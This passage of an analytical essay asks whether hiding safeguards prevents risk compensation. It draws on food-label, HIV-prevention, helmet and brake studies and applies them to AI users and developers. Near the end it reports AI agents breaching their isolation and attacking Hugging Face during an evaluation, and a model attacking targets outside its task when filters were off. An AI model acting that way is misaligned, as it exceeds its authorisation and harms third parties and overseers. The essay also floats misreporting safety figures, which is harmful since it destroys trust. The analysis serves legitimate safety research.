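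Farmers were deciding how much effort to make rather than how much danger to accept. Those who expected better seed made more effort, because effort and good seed make each other more worthwhile. Protection is usually a substitute for care, so people who expect it take less care. Bulte and colleagues mention a case closer to risk compensation, in which farmers may watch their plants less closely if a supplier says that the seed resists drought or pests.

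The experiment still bears on the claim that hiding a safeguard keeps perceived safety low. Farmers in the blinded trial had heard that their bag might contain improved seed and that this seed was more productive. Their harvests matched those of farmers who knew they had improved seed, so uncertainty seems to have left them about as hopeful as knowing would have. Bulte and colleagues suggest that taking part in a blinded trial may itself feel like receiving the treatment. In a later Tanzanian experiment, reported in *Low-Quality Seeds, Labor Supply and Economic Returns*, Bulte, Di Falco and colleagues (2023) found that improved seed raised harvests among fully informed farmers, but that the gain shrank when farmers were unsure what they had, mainly because they put their labour elsewhere. People who suspect that they have a benefit may therefore act as if they had it or as if they didn't,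 so the designer of a hidden safeguard cannot assume that people will act cautiously.

### Labels on food

Food experiments are closer to risk compensation, because a healthier recipe gives people a reason to eat more. *Information About the Fat Content of Preloads Influences Energy Intake* (1995) describes a test with 48 healthy women who were not dieting. On separate occasions, each woman ate 350 grams of one of three yogurts, or no yogurt, and had lunch half an hour later. Two of the yogurts were similar in energy, but one was low in fat and the other high. Half the women saw accurate labels about fat, and the rest saw none.

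Women who saw the labels consumed more energy at lunch after the low-fat yogurt than after the high-fat one. Women who saw no labels did the opposite, so the recipe alone cannot explain the first group's higher intake. Total intake including dinner was also higher after the labelled low-fat yogurt. The labels were true, but the women may have wrongly assumed that less fat meant less energy in this yogurt. In terms of Trammell's model, perceived safety rose when actual safety had hardly changed. An accurate statement about one property of a product can therefore cause overconfidence about another.

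A longer experiment used potato crisps. For two periods of ten days, 95 people ate as many crisps as they liked as an afternoon snack. The crisps were ordinary in one period and fat-free in the other, made with the fat substitute olestra. In one condition participants received nutrition information about the crisps, and in the other they did not know that the crisps differed. Everyone took in less fat and energy from the snack when eating the fat-free crisps. The information affected restrained eaters, people who deliberately limit what they eat. When they knew which crisps were fat-free, they ate more of those than of the ordinary ones, but not enough to cancel the reduction in fat and energy.

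Over the whole day, participants still ate less fat with the fat-free crisps, but their energy intake did not differ significantly. Participants, including those who did not know any energy was missing, may have made it up at other meals. If so, hiding the recipe would not have prevented this compensation. But the daily figures come from food diaries that participants filled in only twice in each period, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

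The largest offset appeared in an experiment by Liem, Miremadi and colleagues (2012), *Health labelling can influence taste perception and use of table salt*. Fifty Australians received nine servings of chicken noodle soup over three weekly sessions. The soups had the usual amount of sodium, 15 percent less or 30 percent less. Each recipe came once with no health label, once with the words "Now reduced in salt, great taste" and once with the Australian Heart Foundation's tick, a logo for healthier foods. After tasting a spoonful, participants could add salt from a shaker, which the researchers weighed before and after.

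With every recipe, more people added salt when the packet carried the reduced-salt label, and those who did used more. When the soup had 30 percent less sodium and the label said so, people who added salt ended up with 8 percent more sodium than the ordinary soup contained. That is an *f* of about −1.3, more than a complete offset. This figure excludes people who added no salt, so the offset for the whole group was smaller.

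Even so, this was probably not risk compensation. If participants had added salt because the soup seemed healthy enough to allow it, the tick should have had a similar effect, since it also marks a food as healthier. But fewer people added salt with the tick than with the reduced-salt label. The reduced-salt label seems to have made the soup taste less salty. On a scale where 5 means just right, participants rated the saltiness of the same ordinary soup at 6.8 with no label and 5.5 with the reduced-salt label. *Impact of Health Labels on Flavor Perception and Emotional Profiling* reports that people also found identical cheese less salty when it was labelled as reduced-salt.

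The soup experiment supports keeping quiet about a safeguard because publicity can undo its benefit by making a product seem worse, whereas the argument for unseen safeguards is that publicity can do so by making the product seem safer. Only 28 percent of participants added salt to the soups with 15 percent less sodium, and Liem and colleagues concluded that a reduction of this size might be feasible as long as nobody draws consumers' attention to it. They tested mostly young, well-educated people in a laboratory, where little else competed with the label for their attention. Unilever, a food company, produced the soups and employed one of the researchers.

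### HIV prevention pills

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid infection. The blinded iPrEx trial gave either daily PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. Participants weren't told which pill they had, so Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, asked which they thought they were taking. After 12 weeks, 25 percent thought they had the drug, 10 percent thought they had the placebo and 65 percent said they did not know. People in both arms guessed alike, so the researchers could compare groups with different beliefs but the same average protection.

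Believing they had the drug did not lead participants to take more risks. Marcus and colleagues studied participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom in the three months before the trial. Those who thought they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report having it later as those who thought they had the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Participants might have misreported their sexual behavior to interviewers, so the researchers also used blood tests. Syphilis was no more common among those who believed they had the drug. Among participants actually taking the placebo, those who thought they had the drug had 0.8 times the HIV infection rate of those who thought they had the placebo (0.4 to 1.8).

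Participants who later believed they had the drug had reported more partners before anyone took a pill, an average of 12.8 compared with 7.7. If researchers had measured belief and behaviour only once, they would have found that these participants took more risk and might have concluded that the belief was the cause. Marcus and colleagues suggest that riskier sex lives may instead have made people more inclined to believe they had the drug, because the belief eased their worries.

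These results do not rule out risk compensation, as the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a substantial increase in risk. Participants' beliefs were not randomly assigned, and all participants received monthly counselling on reducing risk. Few felt well protected. Of the 2,205 who answered the question, only 177 both thought they had the drug and rated it as highly effective. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* makes the general objection that people in placebo-controlled trials did not know whether they were taking PrEP or whether it worked, and so had little reason to change their behaviour.

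In an American safety trial described in *Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, some men started the study drug immediately and others after a delay, so the comparison did not depend on guesses. The average number of male partners in three months fell from 7.25 at the start to 6.02 in months 3 to 9. It fell about equally in both groups, although the delayed group had no pills yet, and it did not rise when that group began taking the drug.

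*Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* cites a French survey in which up to 27 percent of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42 percent said they might use them less. The early trials found no such drop in condom use. The two findings do not contradict each other, because survey respondents were considering a drug they would know they were taking, while most people in a blinded trial do not know whether they are taking it.

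The PROUD trial in England tested PrEP under conditions closer to those in the survey. According to *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, the researchers left the trial open to learn whether risk compensation would counteract the drug's benefit. They randomly assigned 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom to start PrEP at once or after a year. In October 2014, early evidence of effectiveness led the steering committee to recommend offering PrEP to the men who were still waiting. Since the men taking the drug knew it, that effectiveness already reflected any extra risks they took, so compensation did not cancel the benefit. The trial cannot show whether secrecy would have made the benefit larger, because no one took the drug without knowing it.

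Comparing a blinded trial with a separate open one does not solve this problem. Researchers have studied PrEP both ways among couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner has HIV. *Characteristics of HIV-1 Serodiscordant Couples Enrolled in a Clinical Trial* describes the blinded Partners PrEP trial, in which 27 percent of the 4,758 couples reported unprotected sex in the month before they enrolled. In the open study in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation*, 65 percent of couples were having sex without condoms before PrEP. The two groups already differed, so any later difference between the studies could reflect who took part rather than what they knew.

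In the open study, the share having sex without condoms dropped to 32 percent in the month after the uninfected partner started PrEP and stayed near that level for two years. This is the opposite of risk compensation, but the study followed couples without a comparison group, so something other than the pills may have caused the drop. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* also mentions recent studies suggesting that risky behaviour does increase among men who have sex with men once they start PrEP.

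Some groups have little room to increase the risky behavior that researchers usually measure. *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* followed African women who had either started PrEP or declined it. At the start, 89 percent said they had not used a condom the last time they had sex. That share could hardly rise, and it did not differ between the two groups. Women who started PrEP were more likely to report new partners, but they had chosen to take it, perhaps because they had new partners.

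### Helmets without an explanation

Gamble and Walker did the reverse of these experiments, giving everyone the same explanation but different equipment. The 80 participants wore the supposed eye tracker on either a helmet or a cap while playing a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. They could bank the money at any time but lost it if the balloon burst. On balloons that did not burst, participants in helmets averaged 40.4 presses and those in caps averaged 31.1. Participants in helmets also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire, 23.2 compared with 18.8.

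Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmet does not seem to have worked by calming people. It may have made them think of safety, as Gamble and Walker suggest. But they measured only anxiety before fitting the headgear, not risk taking or sensation seeking. With about 40 people in each group, the participants who got helmets may by chance have been bolder already, which would explain why they scored higher on both measures. Gamble and Walker also planned the sample to detect only a fairly large effect. When an experiment this small finds a statistically significant difference, the true effect is often smaller than the one measured.

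Studies of people cycling give mixed results. Gamble and Walker discuss an experiment by Fyhri and Phillips in which habitual helmet wearers took fewer risks going downhill without a helmet, but people who did not normally wear one rode no faster when they put one on. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reviews meta-analyses of crashes and concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour. These findings don't refute the laboratory result, since cyclists know what a helmet is for, but they give little reason to expect a large effect on the road.

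### Whether motive explains the differences

Some of these results fit Hedlund's motivation factor, the rule that people compensate only if they have a reason to. The restrained eaters in the crisp experiment had been limiting what they ate, and the information removed their reason to. They also meet one of Elvik's conditions for compensation, since they had already adapted to the risk that the new recipe reduced. Couples in which one partner has HIV may be less eager to give up condoms than the men in the French survey, which could explain why they behaved differently from men who have sex with men.

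The yogurt experiment is a problem for this explanation, because half of the women in it were restrained eaters and restraint made no difference to how much they ate. Only one of the two experiments that compared people with stronger and weaker reasons to hold back found that those reasons mattered. The helmet result, if it is real, is even harder to explain by motive, because the helmet gave nobody a reason to play the balloon game more boldly.

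Participants also differed in how sure they were of their protection. The women's yogurt was clearly labeled, whereas most people in iPrEx didn't know which pill they had. The iPrEx participants may have had a strong motive to take more risk but held back because they did not feel protected. If so, we can learn little from the trial about what they would have done with full information, and the increases in later studies of men who knew they were taking PrEP are what we would expect from the first premise.

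The harm a mistake would cause may also matter. Someone who wrongly believes that a yogurt is low in energy eats a little too much, whereas trusting a placebo to prevent HIV may lead to infection. Elvik expected less compensation where the likely damage is large, although he was writing about damage to vehicles. In these experiments, the people with most to lose from a mistake were also the least certain of their protection, so the results cannot show whether the danger or the uncertainty kept them careful. A trial could help to separate these explanations, without leaving anyone unprotected, by giving all PrEP users the real drug but telling some more than others about how well it works.

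## Protection that people discover without being told

People can notice the protection many safeguards give just by using them. A driver whose brakes have improved overnight will notice within a few stops, whether or not the garage mentions it. People who take PrEP, by contrast, learn little from use about how well it works, because they cannot feel an infection that did not happen. Learning from use is the main objection to the argument's second premise, that hiding a safeguard keeps perceived safety lower than publicizing it would. If people find out for themselves how safe they are, secrecy may only delay risk compensation.

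People can learn that they are safer without discovering the safeguard. A user who finds that an AI system rarely makes mistakes may stop checking its answers without suspecting that a filter is removing the mistakes. The company has kept its filter secret, but the user has still noticed the increase in safety and responded to it.

### Brakes that drivers can feel

According to Vrolix, Lund and O'Neill argued in 1986 that car safety measures that make a crash less likely often give drivers direct and immediate feedback, so drivers may change how they drive. Measures that protect people during a crash usually give no feedback beforehand and should leave driving unchanged. O'Neill and Williams later included better brakes, headlights and handling among the measures that drivers can feel. Airbags, stronger windscreens and signposts that break away on impact do not affect the task of driving,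 and drivers often don't know about them.

People can learn quickly by feel. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) describes a 1976 experiment in which Evans and Herman used a car whose acceleration they could restrict. After a few standing starts, drivers judged the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of an oncoming car. Full acceleration gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the added margin. The same people drove under both conditions, so differences between cautious and bold drivers cannot explain the result.

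Worn brakes are a rough real-world counterpart, since nobody tells drivers about each small loss of stopping power. Evans reports that when he and Rothery watched two junctions with traffic lights, drivers of newer cars braked harder when stopping and were more likely to enter the junction after the light had turned red. The drivers of older cars may have been allowing for their cars' poorer condition, or they may have been more cautious people or had less need to hurry.

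Most of the research on protection that people can feel concerns antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. One German engineer had predicted from test-track results and crash data that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested the brakes in Munich by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without them.

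The cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Vrolix, their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Evans adds that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. He therefore thought the brakes reduced harm, but by less than the engineers expected, which puts *f* between −1 and 0.

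Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and matched the recordings to questionnaires the drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 kilometres an hour, that is about 13 metres closer. Speed did not differ, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own. The study did not assign the brakes at random, so the drivers who had them may already have tended to follow closely.

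Neither taxi study can show whether drivers reacted to the feel of antilock brakes or to knowing that they had them. Smiley and Rochford came closer to separating the two in a closed-course experiment with 80 drivers, described in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), a report for the American road-safety agency. Forty people drove with antilock brakes after hearing an explanation of their benefits, and half of these also had 30 minutes of practice in emergency stops. The other 40 drove with standard brakes, again half of them with practice.

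Only the drivers who had both heard the explanation and practised with antilock brakes drove significantly faster than those with standard brakes. On wet surfaces the increase in speed was small, but Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* reports that it was enough to make emergency stopping distances no better than with standard brakes. Drivers who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster, but they did press the brake pedal harder, and Smiley and Rochford attributed the changes in behaviour more to knowledge than to practice. The experiment did not include drivers who practised with antilock brakes without ever hearing about them, the group needed to settle whether hidden safeguards have the same effect.

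On public roads, the evidence for faster driving is weaker. Mazzae and colleagues measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and used licence plates to find out which cars had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes had slightly higher average speeds at every site, but the difference was never significant. They concluded that drivers were not adapting to antilock brakes in ordinary driving. That conclusion is too broad, because they measured only speed, and in Oslo the difference was in following distance.

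Ordinary drivers may also have had little chance to learn what antilock brakes can do. In an earlier American experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, a Styrofoam car suddenly moved into the path of unsuspecting drivers. On dry pavement, 69 percent did not brake hard enough to activate antilock brakes or lock the wheels. In a national telephone survey, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had the system. Taxi drivers spend all day in traffic and have many more chances to discover what the brakes can do, which may be why the clearest offsets come from taxis.

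Ignorance can also stop a safeguard from working. The survey found that drivers often misread the pedal sensations that antilock brakes produce, and that some might respond by lifting their foot. Another study, quoted by Mazzae and colleagues, found that drivers who did not know about the system or had no experience with it braked almost as if they did not have it. Hiding a safeguard that needs the user's cooperation therefore prevents some risk compensation but also loses some of the protection.

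### Airbags and stability control

Sagberg and colleagues concluded that drivers compensate more for antilock brakes than for airbags. This agrees with Lund and O'Neill, but the devices also differ in what they offer. Good brakes let a driver follow closely and still avoid a collision, whereas a driver protected by an airbag still ends up with a wrecked car. O'Neill and Williams argue against Wilde that people still care about avoiding a crash they will probably survive. Drivers may therefore ignore an airbag because they cannot feel it or because it gives them little reason to drive faster.

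Some insurance data point to an offset for airbags. Vrolix describes a study by Hoffer and Millner of 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard equipment. Compared with other cars, injury claims became more frequent for 16 of the models, and collision damage claims became more frequent for 18. A later analysis covering more years found more injury claims in two of its four yearly comparisons and no effect in the other two. O'Neill and Williams object that many other studies found significantly fewer driver deaths in cars with airbags. Both findings can be true if airbags save lives in severe crashes while drivers have more minor ones. But an offset is a weak argument for keeping safeguards secret if deaths still fall substantially.

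Evans's example of a truly unnoticed device is the side-guard beam, a steel bar inside a car door. Since most people don't know it is there, he reasoned that *f* must be very close to zero. A few drivers might see news reports or national accident figures, but he thought these would have a tiny effect in the short term. He inferred this without measuring it, though the inference is hard to dispute.

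Electronic stability control falls between the hidden beam and antilock brakes in how easily drivers notice it. When a car starts to slide, the system brakes individual wheels to turn it back the way the driver is steering. Like antilock brakes, it makes crashes less likely, so under Elvik's fourth condition we would expect drivers to compensate. Yet it appears to have reduced every kind of accident except those involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and early studies claimed reductions in crashes and injuries of up to 35 percent. Antilock brakes, by contrast, were associated with more overturned cars and more collisions with fixed objects.

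Feedback could explain the difference, because a careful driver may go for years without triggering stability control. Stability control's engineering effect could also explain it, if the effect is too large for riskier driving to offset. Comparing owners who know they have the system with owners who don't know would help. If almost a fifth of drivers were unsure about antilock brakes, which they can feel through the pedal, many may also overlook a system that acts more rarely.

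### Vigilance when errors are rare

A silent safeguard can also make people less watchful by leaving them fewer problems to find. People who rarely encounter a target miss a larger share of the targets that do appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Observers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, observers stopped searching sooner.

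Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, found the same pattern with email. Participants played clerks handling 300 messages, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Each participant in that group saw only about three attacks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Sawyer and Hancock called the result a prevalence paradox, because software that blocks most attacks makes its users worse at catching the rest.

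The software is still useful despite the paradox. Suppose an inspector sees 1,000 items with 100 faults and misses 16 percent of them, as in Wolfe's experiment. A hidden filter then removes 90 of the faults. If the inspector's attention stayed the same, 1.6 faults would get through on average instead of 16. At the higher miss rate of 30 percent, 3 get through. The filter has then cut undetected faults by 81 percent instead of 90, a small offset, with an *f* of about −0.1.

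This mechanism can work without anyone telling the inspector about the filter. Concealment may still help if an announcement would make the inspector even less attentive, but neither experiment compared an announced filter with an unannounced one. Research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, has the reverse limitation, because the drivers knew the system was on. In one test-track study that Vrolix reports, 18 drivers had to brake when the brake lights of the car in front came on. They braked within a safe time about a third less often when the system was active.

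### How quickly users learn

How long a hidden safeguard keeps perceived safety low depends on how often the user would otherwise have seen something go wrong. Take a user who expects 5 percent of an AI system's outputs to be wrong. Statisticians can describe this belief with a Beta(1,19) prior, which treats the user as someone who has already seen 20 outputs, one of them wrong. After more experience, the user's estimate becomes:

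estimated error rate = (1 + errors seen) / (20 + outputs seen)

Now suppose that a hidden filter has cut the true rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If the user recognizes every error, the estimate will on average fall as follows:

| Outputs seen | Errors seen, on average | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.75% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.25% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.6% |

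After 20 outputs, the user's estimate has already moved halfway to the true value, and after 200 outputs, about nine tenths of the way. An announcement might have brought the estimate down to 0.5 percent on the first day. For a regular user, hiding the filter therefore only delays the change in the estimate.

This delay can still be useful. After ten uses, a person still expects 3.5 percent of outputs to be wrong and has reason to check most of them. People with firmer expectations also learn more slowly. If a user's expectation of 5 percent rests on the equivalent of 200 earlier outputs, seeing one error in 200 new outputs would lower it only to 2.75 percent.

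Users don't recognize every error, however, and the ones they miss make the system look safer than it is. If the user in the example notices only half of the errors, the estimate after 1,000 outputs averages 0.34 percent, which is below the true rate. A user who responds by checking less will notice fewer errors still. Experience can therefore produce overconfidence that an accurate figure might have prevented.

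Secrecy is most dangerous if the filter later fails. Suppose it stops working after the user has seen 200 outputs, and the error rate returns to 5 percent. Twenty more outputs, one of them wrong, raise the user's estimate of the error rate only from 0.9 to 1.25 percent. The estimate takes about 220 outputs to get halfway back to 5 percent, although it took only 20 to fall by half. A user who did not know about the filter has no reason to suspect a sudden change and may dismiss the first new errors as bad luck, whereas one who knew could at least ask whether it was still running.

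Users learn slowly from experience when disasters are rare. Suppose a user expects a disaster once in 100,000 uses and holds this belief about as firmly as if it were based on 100,000 uses. After 200 uses without trouble, the user's estimate has fallen only from 10 in a million to 9.98 in a million. Halving it would take another 100,000 uneventful uses. If a hidden safeguard makes the disaster ten times less likely, this user has practically no chance of discovering that from experience, so secrecy could keep perceived safety low for years.

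This is the best case for hiding a safeguard, but two things weaken it. First, an organisation that handles 100,000 requests a week gains as much experience in that week as an individual would in a lifetime. Second, people may not estimate the risks of small errors and disasters separately. A user who has seen 200 good answers may conclude that the system is reliable in general, much as the women in the yogurt experiment seem to have assumed that low fat meant low energy.

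### Approvals by experienced users of AI agents

Programmers who work with AI agents can learn quickly. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions.

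In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how this oversight changes with experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over that range, from about 5 to about 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop reviewing each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary.

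That reading is plausible, but the increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention. The agent's own pauses are also a check. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

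Users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. They could be reviewing carefully and finding that 93 percent of the requests are harmless, or they could be clicking without reading. The prevalence effect gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, since dangerous requests are presumably rare.

The figures on automatic approval would look much the same under two explanations. The growth may be risk compensation, in which users check less because they find that little goes wrong, partly because of safeguards they never see. Or users may have learned which tasks the agent does well and trust it only with those. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, mentions another possibility. Because manual approval is the default, some users may be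 changing the settings to suit a preference they had from the start.

The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so as they gained experience, they were also using later versions of the product. But the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, without jumping when a new model came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who reach 750 sessions are also not a random sample of beginners, since those who distrusted the agent may have given up long before.

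Judging whether the added trust is justified requires knowing how many harmful actions users let through and how many they would have caught by checking. Approval and interruption rates don't show either number. Anthropic argues that users still give the agent less freedom than it could handle, and The Decoder reports that the company supports this with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This measures the model's ability to finish long tasks, but an agent with that ability may still make harmful mistakes along the way, such as deleting the wrong file.

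A company could separate the explanations by giving a random group of users an extra filter without telling them, then comparing how often both groups switched to automatic approval. If the group with the extra filter switched sooner, the filter would be the cause. Those users might also be right to switch, because they would see fewer errors. As in Trammell's model, a person can judge safety accurately and still offset part of it by taking more risk, so evidence that experienced users trust their agents for good reason would not rule out offsetting.

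## Whether developers offset, and whether anything can be hidden from them

The argument's third premise requires hiding the safeguard from the people who would offset it. This is difficult with developers, because they build most of the safeguards on their own models. They write the filters, train the models to refuse dangerous requests and run the tests before release. As Trammell noted, even a safety method that outsiders discover presumably does nothing until the developer knows about it and uses it.

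Trammell's own example of possible offsetting by developers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the sort they prefer. This training makes models more reliable, and Trammell thought it might have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Secrecy would not have helped in this case, because those companies ran the training themselves.

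The engineers who build a developer's filter, though, are not usually the executives who choose the release date. A safety team could report that its filter stops 90 percent of dangerous requests when its tests show 99 percent, and the executives might then hold back a model they would otherwise have released. But this works only while the executives trust the team's figures, and they would lose that trust if they found out.

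### Safeguards that somebody else runs

Organizations other than the developer run some safeguards. Suppose a government gets DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more strictly. A model that gives out advice about pathogens then becomes less dangerous, because anyone who follows the advice will have more trouble getting the DNA. The developer may not know how well this screening works. A cloud provider could likewise monitor its network for programs that try to copy themselves elsewhere, without telling the AI companies that rent its computers.

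Either measure might keep a developer's perceived safety below its actual safety for a time. But DNA suppliers would have to know the new rules, and a developer will ask why if the cloud provider shuts down its program. A developer that doesn't know about a protection can also lose it by accident, for example by moving to a cheaper provider without such monitoring.

A regulator or auditor could hide a safety margin instead of a device. The plate in a lift gives a maximum load well below what the cables can bear. Similarly, an outside body could work out how capable a model can safely be and publish a lower figure. In Trammell's model, a developer that believed the lower figure would stop earlier, and survival would be more likely. However, people know that lifts have a margin, and some squeeze in one more passenger. A developer that suspects a margin will add back its guess at the size, and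 if the guess is too high, it may take more risk than it would have with an honest figure. If the regulator can enforce its limit, the developer has to stop there whatever it believes, so the margin need not be secret.

Suppliers of computing power can also restrain developers openly, through its price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Everyone in the model knows everyone else's situation. Whether a higher price makes disaster less likely depends on three numbers: α and β, which measure how well safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power spent on them, and θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. When the companies are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if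 θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper computing lets a company double the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. This multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power (α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, and if θ is 0.5, they rise by 19 percent. So a government that makes computing more expensive improves safety only if better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does.

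### Release that depends on safeguards

AI companies' safety policies often permit a more dangerous model once certain protections are in place. The company names a level of capability, such as the ability to help someone break into well-defended networks, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that reaches it. The company can release such a model only because of these safeguards, so it must know about them.

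Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers one model offered with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Varying the safeguards lets a company sell a model widely while giving selected customers a less restricted version.

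OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that the company plans to widen access and loosen those restrictions through a separate programme. Without the restrictions, Astra is more dangerous than its predecessor. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that when testers switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. It did so without being asked, through software the targets relied on. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

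In both cases a company used safeguards to release something it would otherwise have had more reason to hold back. It used the safety gain deliberately, and need not have misjudged how safe the model was. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident in its first year without safeguards and a 1 percent chance with them, while the older model it replaces has a 0.5 percent chance. Releasing the new model with safeguards doubles the risk. The company may know this and accept it for the sake of what the new model can do, or it may wrongly believe that the safeguards cut the risk to 0.1 percent and that it is making its customers safer. The release depended on that mistake only if the company would have held the model back had it known the true figure.

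Better measurement can help when a company takes more risk because it overrates its safeguards. A company that judges them accurately may also take more risk, and stopping it would require a binding rule, because safeguards can't be hidden from the company that installed them. Outsiders can rarely tell from system cards and launch announcements whether a company overrated its safeguards. They would need the company's forecast of how often a safeguard would fail and a count of how often it did.

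The companies' own tests provide some evidence that they overrate their safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI evidently relied on a barrier that did not hold, though it might have run the same test even if it had trusted the barrier less.

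A safeguard that worked on one model may also fail on the next. *Against racing to AGI* points out that some safety methods work only while capabilities stay within a certain range, so a developer that uses such a method to justify building a more capable model may lose the protection when it builds one. Testing the safeguards on the new model reduces this danger, but a racing developer has less time to test at each level of capability.

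### How much restraint there is to lose

Developers can offset a safeguard only if fear of the danger was holding them back. In 2024, one commenter on Trammell's post saw little sign that AI developers were showing "meaningful restraint", which the commenter defined as doing much less than they could if they didn't worry about safety. The commenter thought this might never change, whereas Trammell expected it to.

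The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, and the new version seems to restrain the company less. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

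After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised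 to do.

The shelved release is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had a more advanced model that it could have sold. The August pauses are weaker evidence because they were short and covered only part of the companies' work, and OpenAI began releasing Astra within a week of restarting its largest run. They show that companies slow down after something has gone wrong, but the companies could still be working at nearly full speed the rest of the time. Commercial caution may also explain part of the GPT-6.1 decision, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

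Still, developers now have more to offset than the commenter saw in 2024. Under OpenAI's condition for resuming training, a new safeguard could restart work that had stopped for lack of one. If an outside researcher gave the company a reliable way to keep agents within their instructions, GPT-6.1 Astra might reach the public sooner. The method would make the model safer but would also put a more powerful model into use. None of these reports includes the figures needed to tell which effect would be larger, so *f* for an AI developer remains a guess.

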